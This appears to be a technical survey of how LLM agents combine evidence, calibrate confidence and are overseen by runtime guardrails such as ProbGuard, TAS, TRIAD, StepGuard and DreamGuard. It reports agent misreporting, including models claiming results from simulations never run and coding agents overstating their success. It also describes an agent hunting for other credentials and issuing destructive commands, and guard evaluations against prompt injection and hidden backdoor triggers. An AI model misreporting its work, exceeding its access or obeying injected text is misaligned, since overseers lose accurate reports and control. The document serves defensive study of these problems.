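Reliability weights are supposed to limit such errors. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest one way to set them from each agent's record. After each task's result comes in, the agent gets a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability its message gave to that result. Its weight shrinks exponentially as its total penalty grows. As written, this rule lowers an agent's weight every time the controller uses it. An agent that gave the right result a probability of 90% on each of 100 tasks has a total penalty of 10.5, so it gets a smaller weight than one that gave it 50% on each of five tasks, whose total is 3.5. Averaging the penalties would solve this, but the controller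 still couldn't tell from accuracy records that two agents rely on the same source, because both would score equally well.

The controller also needs past results to learn how to interpret a message. In programming, tests supply a result for every candidate they run on. But among 200 old directories, only about ten would still be needed. If the logs for two of those ten showed no reads, the designer would estimate that 20% of needed directories have such logs, with a typical error of about 13 percentage points. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a controller only moves the difficulty into this estimation step. They recommend recalibrating as results come in and using lower weights when the estimates are doubtful.

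### Counting the same log twice

Suppose two language models each read the access log without error and report no reads. The first report lowers the probability of need from 5% to 1.16%. The second adds no information, because any error-free reading of the same log gives the same result. But if the controller treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 20% ÷ 90% twice.

| How the controller counts | Probability of need | Risk of permanent loss if deleted | Under a cap of 0.1% |
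|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.16% | 0.116% | Deletion forbidden |
| Two reports, as if independent | 0.26% | 0.026% | Deletion allowed |
| Two reports, each with a weight of one half | 1.16% | 0.116% | Deletion forbidden |

The forbidden deletion passes the cap even though nobody has learned anything new about the directory. Weighting each report by one half restores the right answer, because two half-strength updates equal one full update.

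Double counting can also make an agent too careful. If both models report reads, the agent puts the probability that the directory is needed at 77% instead of 29.6%. It then leaves the directory alone instead of asking the owner, and loses 3.04 points on average compared with asking.

A system can use a language model to produce many reports from one document very cheaply. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) used more than 20,000 model calls to measure the effect of combining such reports as if they were independent. The true value fell within the system's stated range 94% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence. The problem disappeared as the number of separate sources rose to 16.

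Bara also proves that the reports alone can't always show whether they share a source. Two models may describe the same log in different words, and two independent witnesses may write nearly the same sentence. In his experiment, a program that grouped similar reports responded strongly to how the evidence was presented, but its estimate hardly changed when the number of true sources changed fourfold. A controller should therefore record which files each agent opened instead of comparing what the agents wrote.

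### When models share mistakes

Reading different files doesn't make two models fully independent, because they may misinterpret evidence in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. This makes the problem hard to solve by switching to more accurate models.

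One common formula gives each of m reports a weight of

1 ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)],

where ρ is the correlation between them. For two perfect copies, ρ is 1 and the weight is one half. Bara, who credits the formula to Wu, shows that it is exact when the reports' errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models used as judges. The formula counts them as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme result, in which ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes even when they all agreed.

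A majority vote can be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

### Why counting each source once can also be wrong

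Having the controller count each source only once is simple, but it discards useful evidence when a second reading can correct errors in the first. Suppose two models read the same log and misread it at the rates given earlier, independently of each other. If both report no reads, the correct probability of need is 1.21%. Treating the reports as independent evidence gives 0.51%, which would let the deletion pass the cap. Giving each report a weight of one half gives 1.62%, the same as a single report. The correct weight is about 0.63. Further readings could not push the probability below 1.16%, its value if the log were known for certain to contain no reads.

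Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much evidence repeated reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. Two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and the researchers varied the dependence between reports from the same source. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table compares the measured number of equivalent independent reports with the number the formula above gives.

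| Dependence between reports | Exact value | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula comes close but slightly overstates the evidence in between, because yes-or-no reports don't have normally distributed errors.

Shao and colleagues then told four language models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error of the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when reports were independent and better when they were copies.

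A designer therefore has to measure whether such an instruction helps a particular model, because a model can follow the rule without giving better probabilities. The designer also has to set the weights carefully. If two models read the same log perfectly but the designer puts their correlation at 0.8 instead of 1, each report gets a weight of 0.56. The probability of need is then 0.98%, which puts the deletion just within the cap. Methods such as the one in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) correct for dependence between agents that share a base model. When two agents read the same log, recording which files they opened is simpler and probably safer.

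### How language models revise their beliefs

A controller would have less to do if language models updated their beliefs correctly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in models' probabilities after new evidence with the change required by Bayes' rule. Larger models came closer, but all of them updated too little. The best model, with nearly 15 billion parameters, moved on average about 48% as far as it should have, measured in log odds. At that rate, reads in the access log would raise the probability of need from 5% to 12.5% instead of 29.6%. The study covered only models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and part of the shortfall may come from how it measured belief.

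A Bayesian agent's current probability must also equal the average of the probabilities it could hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. For the directory, 86.5% of logs lead to a probability of 1.16% and 13.5% lead to one of 29.6%, which gives a weighted average of 5%. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models failed this test on artificial data.

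More recent results depend heavily on whether the model can reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from experimental results. The prompt contained the prior and every probability needed for an exact answer. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent. In a harder version that required simulation, models that couldn't run code reported results from simulations they had never performed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the exact agent once it could run Python.

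This is strong evidence that current models can do the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they can keep a consistent belief over a long job. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether someone could place bets that the model was certain to lose. When each question came in a separate conversation, this was possible in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the share dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' roughly Bayesian updating got worse over long interactions. An agent that works on a server for weeks would benefit from a stored probability shared across its many conversations.

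Language models also don't always act consistently with their own probability estimates, even when those estimates are well calibrated, according to earlier studies cited in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). The studies found that models tended to fall back on their own preferences when a user specified others. A controller avoids this gap between estimates and actions because it calculates the choice from the probability and the designer's scores.

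### What a stated confidence is worth

Coding agents greatly overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely the finished code was to be correct.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
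| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have since replaced these three, but the pattern appears in other tests too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points between stated and actual success. Adding more instructions about uncertainty slightly lowered the agents' average task completion rate across five models, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

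A designer can correct the average estimate using records of past results. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling its estimates. But an estimator that gave 35% for every task would also be well calibrated, and it would be useless for deciding which code to check. Rescaling can't add the information needed to tell successful tasks from failed ones. GPT's estimate was higher for a successful task than for a failed one only 58% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

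Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped Claude and Gemini somewhat, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. It raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. It also made the models less likely to agree on a wrong prediction. When they judged a task before anyone attempted it, all three made the same prediction 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to find bugs in the finished code, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

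The controller therefore treats a statement such as "I am 99% sure that nobody needs this directory" as evidence. Suppose past records show that a model makes this claim for 95% of unneeded directories and 60% of needed ones. The claim then lowers the probability that someone needs the directory from 5% to 3.2%, and at 3.2% the agent should archive it. If the controller instead accepted the model's implied 1% probability of need, it would delete the directory.

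### Passing confidence along a chain of agents

When agents depend on one another's work, a controller also has to estimate whether the whole job will succeed. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes such an estimate for insurance risk modelling. One agent prepares the data, another builds the statistical model, a reviewer checks both, and the last agent explains the result. The Bayesian network has a variable for the success of each stage, with arrows from earlier stages to those that rely on them. Custers and Aslansefat set the graph's structure themselves. Language models can also propose graphs and fill in the probability tables, but with the errors and missing priors described earlier.

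For each agent's output, the program averages the log probabilities that the language model assigned to the tokens and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. A calibration function, fitted to earlier runs, turns the score into a probability of success, which enters the network as evidence. The final variable has a 99% chance of success if modelling, its review and the explanation all succeed, and a 1% chance otherwise.

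In one run, most stages had a probability of about 80%, but the whole job had only 55%. Three independent stages at 82% each would give the same result. Someone looking at each agent separately could easily miss how much risk had built up.

The tests don't show that the estimate can detect bad work. Custers and Aslansefat ran the system on the original data and on 20 deliberately altered datasets, with missing values, added noise and other faults.

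| Language model | Estimated success, original data | Estimated success, altered data | Altered datasets where it noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 58% | 90% |

The estimates hardly changed, although prediction errors rose by 17% to 21%. Llama 2 was the most confident and detected the fewest problems. Qwen's estimate for a dataset with heavy label errors was 61%, slightly above the average for clean data. This fits the score, which measures how likely a description of the data is as text, because faults in the data don't make a fluent description less likely.

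The estimate fell from 87.1% to 59.2% when the researchers raised the randomness of every agent's wording from low to medium. But more random wording lowers the probabilities of the chosen words by design, so the drop doesn't show that the work got worse. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor of uncertainty, not a proof that the output is correct. For the cleanup agent, a direct test of the backup would be better evidence than any measure of how confidently a model wrote about it.

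### Reasons to do without a controller

Many agents today rely on instructions to the language model, and this may be enough. Papamarkou and colleagues concede there is little evidence that lacking an explicit probability model holds such agents back, especially in short jobs where mistakes are easy to correct. They expect a controller to help more when jobs are longer, stakes are higher and there are more tools. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models that did the whole update themselves performed about as well as those inside a strict external framework, so such frameworks may no longer be necessary. They still recommend storing an explicit belief that people can inspect and that stays the same between conversations.

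The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether a controller or a language model should do the calculation. In the experiments where models calculated well, the prompt supplied the probabilities. On a real server, someone has to estimate how often needed directories show no reads, whichever of the two applies Bayes' rule. The controller's advantage is that its rule stays fixed and its numbers are in one place, where a designer can correct them.

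Others argue that a trained policy needs no explicit beliefs. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent which actions lead to good results without a list of hypotheses. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that networks with memory, trained on many related tasks, can behave almost like ideal Bayesian predictors.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models learn a user's taste in flights over five rounds. A model trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and when it disagreed, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice. A model trained on the user's true choices agreed with the assistant 69% of the time, and an untrained one did little better than chance. The researchers could also read approximate beliefs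 from the trained models' internal activity.

Trained policies can therefore contain something like beliefs, and they can act faster than a controller that queries several agents. But the better training signal came from an explicit Bayesian model, which someone had to build first. The stakes used in training are also built into the trained policy. If the owner decides that permanent loss should count for 5,000 points instead of 1,000, the designer can change one number in a controller but may have to retrain a policy.

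Worst-case methods don't use priors. The simplest picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It would leave the directory alone, because the worst score for doing so is 0, compared with −4 for asking and −18 for archiving, so the agent would never free any space. A less extreme version minimises the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an action's score and the best score available in hindsight. It would ask, because asking has a maximum regret of 4 points, compared with 10 for leaving the directory alone, 18 for archiving and 990 for deleting.

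This rule needs only the scores, which makes it attractive when nobody can defend a prior of 5%. However, it gives the same answer whether or not the log shows reads, so the agent would ask the owner about every directory. Papamarkou and colleagues prefer explicit beliefs when an agent must weigh the effort of gathering more information against the risk of acting without it, because beliefs can change as evidence comes in. Other methods without priors, such as those based on confidence bounds, learn by trying actions repeatedly, which is a poor way to find out whether a deletion was safe.

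## What runtime monitors cost and prevent

A developer can add a runtime monitor to an agent without changing how the agent makes decisions. One such monitor, ReSonAte, estimated a simulated car's risk of collision. Developers of language-model agents usually call these monitors guardrails. A guardrail can prevent harm only by interrupting the agent, and it sometimes interrupts work that would have gone well.

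### How ProbGuard predicts a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe for the rest of its task. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, called predicates. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers give at most eight states, and the expert marks the unsafe one.
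2. The agent performs the task several times without the monitor. The program records the sequence of states in each run, called a trace, and counts how often one state follows another. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the probability of that step is 16.85%.
3. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A few traces can't show every possible step, so the program adds one to the count of each step that the expert considers possible.
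4. While the agent runs, the monitor identifies the present state and uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching the unsafe state.
5. If this probability is below the threshold, the monitor intervenes. It either stops the agent or re-prompts it with a warning that states the rule, the current state and the step that makes a violation likely.

The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold makes it intervene earlier. Suppose that when a credential fails, a programming agent asks its owner 60% of the time and looks for another credential the other 40%. Half of the searches end in a destructive command. The probability of staying safe is then 80% when the credential fails and 50% once the agent starts searching. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the credential fails, though 80% of these runs would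 have ended safely anyway. With a threshold of 0.7, it intervenes only when the search begins, and 50% would have ended safely. With a threshold of 0.3, it doesn't intervene before the command. Earlier warnings therefore bring more false alarms, even if every probability in the chain is correct.

The predicates also limit what the monitor can distinguish. A robot that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so both get the same probability. For traffic rules, Wang and colleagues solve this by adding a countdown to the state, such as ten seconds for the car to stop at a yellow light.

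### Stopping the agent or warning it

Wang and colleagues tested the guardrail on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini controlling the robot.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
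| Re-prompt with a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 reduced the unsafe rate by 94% but also reduced completion by 82%. Re-prompting at 0.9 did better than stopping at 0.5 on both measures, so the kind of intervention matters as well as the threshold.

A false alarm does less damage if the agent can continue afterwards, so a stricter threshold is worthwhile. In the directory example, if a monitor blocks the deletion and the agent leaves the directory alone, the score is 0, so blocking is better than deleting only if the probability that someone needs the directory is above 6.9%. If the monitor has the agent archive the directory instead, intervening is better than deleting once that probability reaches 2.5%.

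However, at the 0.9 threshold, the unsafe rate was more than five times as high with re-prompting as with stopping. A designer could combine the two by warning the agent first and stopping it if its next plan is no safer, but the experiment didn't include this.

The best setting depends on how many completed tasks it takes to make up for one unsafe outcome. Below about 0.4 tasks, the owner is better off without the monitor. Re-prompting is best from there to about 3.1, stopping at 0.7 is best from there to 3.8, and stopping at 0.9 is best from 3.8 to 4. Above 4, this agent does more harm than good at every setting, so the owner should leave it off.

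### What the household figures leave open

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Wang and colleagues don't define completion. If it means doing what the user asked, then every run without a violation succeeded, which would be surprising for this model. The completion rate may instead count every run that ended without a violation or an interruption, whether or not the robot finished its task.

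On that second reading, stopping at 0.9 prevented 94% of violations but ended 82% of the runs that would have been safe. Stopping 82% of runs at random would have prevented about 82% of violations, so the chain added little at this setting. At 0.5, the monitor prevented 47% of violations and ended 31% of safe runs. This is a clearer improvement on chance, but it still allowed more than half of violations.

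Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. They would have needed between 530 and 100,000, depending on the household task, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the true one. They acknowledge this and present the test as evidence that the monitor is useful without the guarantee. But if one run in ten ends in a violation, 30 traces have a 4% chance of containing none.

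Adding one to each count prevents the program from treating such a violation as impossible, but it can create false alarms. Suppose the agent visited a state 30 times, three next states are possible, and the unsafe one never occurred. The program gives the unsafe step a probability of 1 in 33, or 3%. If the agent has to pass through ten such states, its estimated probability of staying safe is 74%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene even if the unsafe step never happens.

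GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. A chain also describes only the agent that produced its traces, so switching to a newer model means collecting new traces and learning the chain again.

The delay is less of a problem. Calculating the probability took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. Caching the probability for every state in advance cut the delay to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, 28 for chains with 16 states, and under 50 for those with 32. But each extra predicate can double the number of states, so ten predicates could produce 1,024.

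### Early warnings for a simulated car

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, they measured how long before the event the monitor raised an alarm, and they measured false alarms on safe runs from six others.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
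|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Shortest average warning | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.77 s |
| Median of the seven averages | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 15.84 s |
| Longest average warning | 15.84 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the setting with a 100% false-alarm rate. Warning time alone doesn't show that a monitor is useful, since an alarm that rang from the start of every journey would give an even longer warning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 75% is a share of runs, scenarios or traffic rules.

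A threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms because the monitor raises an alarm only when the probability of a violation exceeds 70%. In three of the seven scenarios, this gave less than a second of warning. One was a left turn in which the monitor estimated the risk of collision at 47% for a slow-moving car, or 57% if another vehicle had priority. Both figures are too low to trigger an alarm at 0.3, and the average warning was 0.34 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.7, which triggers an alarm above 30%, increased the average warning to 23.87 seconds. Wang and colleagues call these probabilities well calibrated, but they don't compare them with how often such cars crashed.

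The ProbGuard paper compares the system's warning times with those of REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. REDriver usually warned later, and at two of its three settings it gave no advance warning in three scenarios. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it isn't clear whether ProbGuard predicts better or just raises the alarm more readily.

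Each check in the car took about 100 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers two metres. The researchers suggest checking only once every ten control cycles, which would add up to about a second to the time the monitor takes to detect a change.

### A shared budget for the worst outcomes

ProbGuard compares the risk with the same threshold at every step. The TAS method, from *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), instead gives the agent one risk budget for the whole job, so a risky step leaves less of it for later steps.

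Every tool call uses up part of a 20-point budget. A set of rules assigns 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points according to how dangerous the tool's name and arguments look. It multiplies the points by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending data and 2.2 for an action that can't be undone, and adds more for outside recipients and personal data. A language model, GPT-5 mini, also rates the risk, and the program combines the two scores.

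Under the rules alone, the cleanup agent would use 0.4 points of its 20-point budget to read a log and 13.2 points (6 × 2.2) to delete a directory. It could therefore delete one directory but not two, and fifty harmless reads would also use up the budget. The rules assign 13.2 points whether the directory is abandoned or in daily use, so only the language model's rating could take into account evidence that the directory is still in use.

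Before each action, the program samples 200 outputs the agent might produce and calculates the points for each. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving slightly more weight to the worst of these, so the result is very similar to CVaR. If the average exceeds the remaining budget, the agent must choose another action. After repeated failures, for example three, the program ends the job with a fixed safe response.

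Pan and colleagues mainly tested the method against prompt injection, text meant to redirect an agent towards an attacker's goal. A direct injection is part of the user's request, while an indirect one is in something else the agent reads. They also tested it against hidden triggers that switch an agent to harmful behaviour. The table gives averages for four models on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks.

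| | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Hidden triggers that succeed | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 61.8% | 63.6% |

The method prevents many attacks without reducing task completion, but nearly half of the direct injections still succeed. Pan and colleagues report average safety improvements of 47.95% for direct and 70.25% for indirect injections, but the averages in their table give reductions of only 41% and 39%.

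They then removed one part of the method at a time. Direct injections succeeded 79% of the time with an ordinary average instead of the worst cases, and 86% without the budget. Both rates are higher than the 77% with no defence, which is hard to explain if the remaining parts help.

Removing the extra weight on the worst samples raised the rate from 45% to 62.5%. But with the published settings, the worst sample gets only about 5% more weight in the average than the mildest one. That difference should hardly matter, so either something else changed in this test or the results vary a lot between runs.

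Their false-alarm figures are also misleading. For GPT-4o on another benchmark, AgentDojo, they report a false-positive rate of 36.68% with TAS and 43.26% with no defence, even though there can be no false alarms without a guard. Each rate equals 100% minus the share of tasks the agent completed, so it also counts failures that have nothing to do with the guard.

TAS takes 2.34 times as much computation as an unprotected agent, and nearly all the extra goes into drawing samples. Deliberately corrupting 10% of the evaluator's risk scores mostly reduced efficiency. Task completion dropped from 63.6% to 59.4%, while direct injections succeeded only slightly more often.

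### When a forecast doesn't help

Some guardrails use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: no forecasts, forecasts that the agent may request and ignore, and an enforced check that blocks an action if the forecast is bad. The table shows the results on digital office tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information. All scores run from 0 to 100.

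| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, enforced check | Completion, no forecast | Completion, enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts lowered safety for two of the four agents. GLM's drop of 1.9 points may be chance, because Qwen's scores varied by 2 points, from 76.8 to 78.8, across three sets of runs without forecasts. Qwen's drop is more convincing, because its score fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points when two other models made the forecasts.

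Free information can't hurt an agent that uses it correctly, so Qwen must have used the forecasts badly. One possible misuse appears in several records, where an agent had already prepared an action and treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation, without checking further. This is dangerous because the forecasters often missed risks, especially those more than one action ahead.

The enforced check raised safety for all four agents on the office tasks. On simulated household tasks, it lowered the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for three of the four, from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT and from 23.0% to 22.4% for Qwen. Gemini's share rose from 20.4% to 33.0%.

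The two smaller drops under the enforced check, for GPT and Qwen, may not be meaningful. When forecasts were optional, GPT never requested one in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower than without the option. That difference must come from chance or from the extra tool in its instructions, and it is larger than either of those drops. The results for GLM and Gemini are harder to explain this way.

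Runs with the enforced check used 6.3 times as many tokens as unguarded runs on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. The agent has to read each forecast, revise any blocked action and submit it for another check.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by reversing every forecast for Qwen on the office tasks. The check then blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that can do very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that a guardrail can detect danger.

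In another version, the check blocked the same kinds of actions, but the researchers replaced its explanation with unrelated text. Safety rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. This suggests that a good explanation mainly helps the agent find another way to finish its task.

### Changing the plan instead of refusing it

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a guardrail built around such explanations. When a harmless request contains an injected instruction, a guard that can only allow or block must either let the attack through or refuse the user's task along with it. TRIAD adds a third option, "update", with written advice on which part of the plan to drop. The agent then revises its plan and the guard checks it again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The cleanup agent, for example, could revise its plan to archive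 a directory instead of deleting it.

The table compares Tri-Guard with an earlier guard, TS-Guard, which rates an action's safety and converts the rating into a yes or no. Both guards ran inside the same system, and the results shown are for the agent Qwen3 32B under indirect injections.

| Guard | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
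| TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Tri-Guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

TS-Guard let slightly fewer attacks succeed than Tri-Guard, but it did so by refusing almost everything. The trade-off was less one-sided with GPT-5.1 as the agent. With TS-Guard, 3.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52% of its tasks, compared with 11.4% and 73% with Tri-Guard. Averaged over four agents and both kinds of injection, Tri-Guard reduced successful attacks from 74% to 10% and raised task completion from 28% to 69%. Completion was low without the guard because the attacks diverted the agents from their tasks.

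A guard also has to recognise when a risky-looking action is harmless. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on pairs of runs with the same history up to one action, which is safe in one run and unsafe in the other. They added harmless runs that used the same tools, so that the model couldn't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. This addresses a weakness of the rules in TAS, which give every deletion a high score.

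A further adjustment after this training gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. Compared with standard training, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds from 13 points to 8. In live tests, it raised task success by up to 6.7 points, while successful attacks increased by at most 0.3 points. Across two benchmarks, StepGuard reduced the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while average task success fell by 2.8 points.

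### False alarms when harm is rare

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the job instead of rereading the whole history. For each proposed action, the network estimates the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over earlier steps. For example, finding a confidential file, moving it to a shared folder and creating a public link may each look routine, but together they leak the file. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using safe jobs to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

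They compared seven guards on the same recorded jobs. The table shows five of them on AgentDojo.

| Guard | Harmful jobs missed | False alarms on safe jobs | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 0.45 s |
| GuardAgent | 42.2% | 30.6% | 7.03 s |
| SafePred | 66.5% | 5.1% | 8.01 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 23.4% | 19.6% | 1.18 s |
| DreamGuard | 23.1% | 29.4% | 0.03 s |

DreamGuard is by far the fastest and misses the fewest harmful jobs, but AgentDoG misses almost as few and raises a third fewer false alarms. DreamGuard was trained on data from the SafetyDrift benchmark, where it missed 3.7% of harmful jobs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Every detection and false-alarm rate on that benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained 27 harmful jobs and 27 safe ones. With one false alarm in 27 safe jobs, the true false-alarm rate could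 still be about 16%.

Harmful jobs are common in benchmarks but presumably rare in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are harmful and the rates in the table apply. Llama Guard would catch 67 of the harmful jobs and raise 624 false alarms, while DreamGuard would catch 77 and raise 2,911. DreamGuard would therefore raise about 240 more false alarms for each additional harmful job it catches.

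If each false alarm leads to a question that loses 4 points, as in the directory example, the questions needed to catch one more harm lose about 960 points in total. That is barely worthwhile if the harm is a permanent loss of 1,000 points, and not worthwhile if the owner can restore a backup at a loss of 50 points. The calculation also assumes that the owner keeps answering carefully through 2,911 false alarms.

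Over a job with 50 actions, these delays would total nearly six minutes for GuardAgent and less than two seconds for DreamGuard. A six-minute delay is usually acceptable in a cleanup job, because the directory stays in place during the checks. A car keeps moving, so a seven-second check would be useless for driving, however accurate it was.

A monitor may also catch a harmful job too late. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96% of harmful jobs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On a security benchmark where the danger usually appears suddenly, it did so in 35%. A guard that detects the hazard only at the hazardous action can still prevent harm by blocking that action, but earlier steps may already need undoing.

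### Why the papers can't be ranked

Lin and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both tested GuardAgent on AgentDojo, but they measured its errors differently. Lin and colleagues scored the guard's verdicts on recorded jobs and found that it missed 42.2% of harmful jobs and raised false alarms on 30.6% of safe ones. Pan and colleagues ran a live agent and reported a miss rate of 5.04% and a false-alarm rate of 65.07%. They counted an attack as missed only if it succeeded, so attacks that failed for reasons other than the guard also lowered the miss rate. As with TAS, their false-alarm rate included every task the agent failed to complete.

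The table shows how much else differs between the tests.

| Study | Agent | Harm measured | Harm, without → with guard | Task success, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, re-prompting at 0.9 | GPT-4o mini | Unsafe household runs | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% (undefined) |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 6.8% → 1.4% | 76.9% → 76.4% |
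| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Successful indirect attacks, Agent Security Bench | 27.4% → 11.4% | 70.4% → 72.8% (under attack) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.6 35B | Successful attacks, two benchmarks | 77.3% lower | 2.8 points lower |

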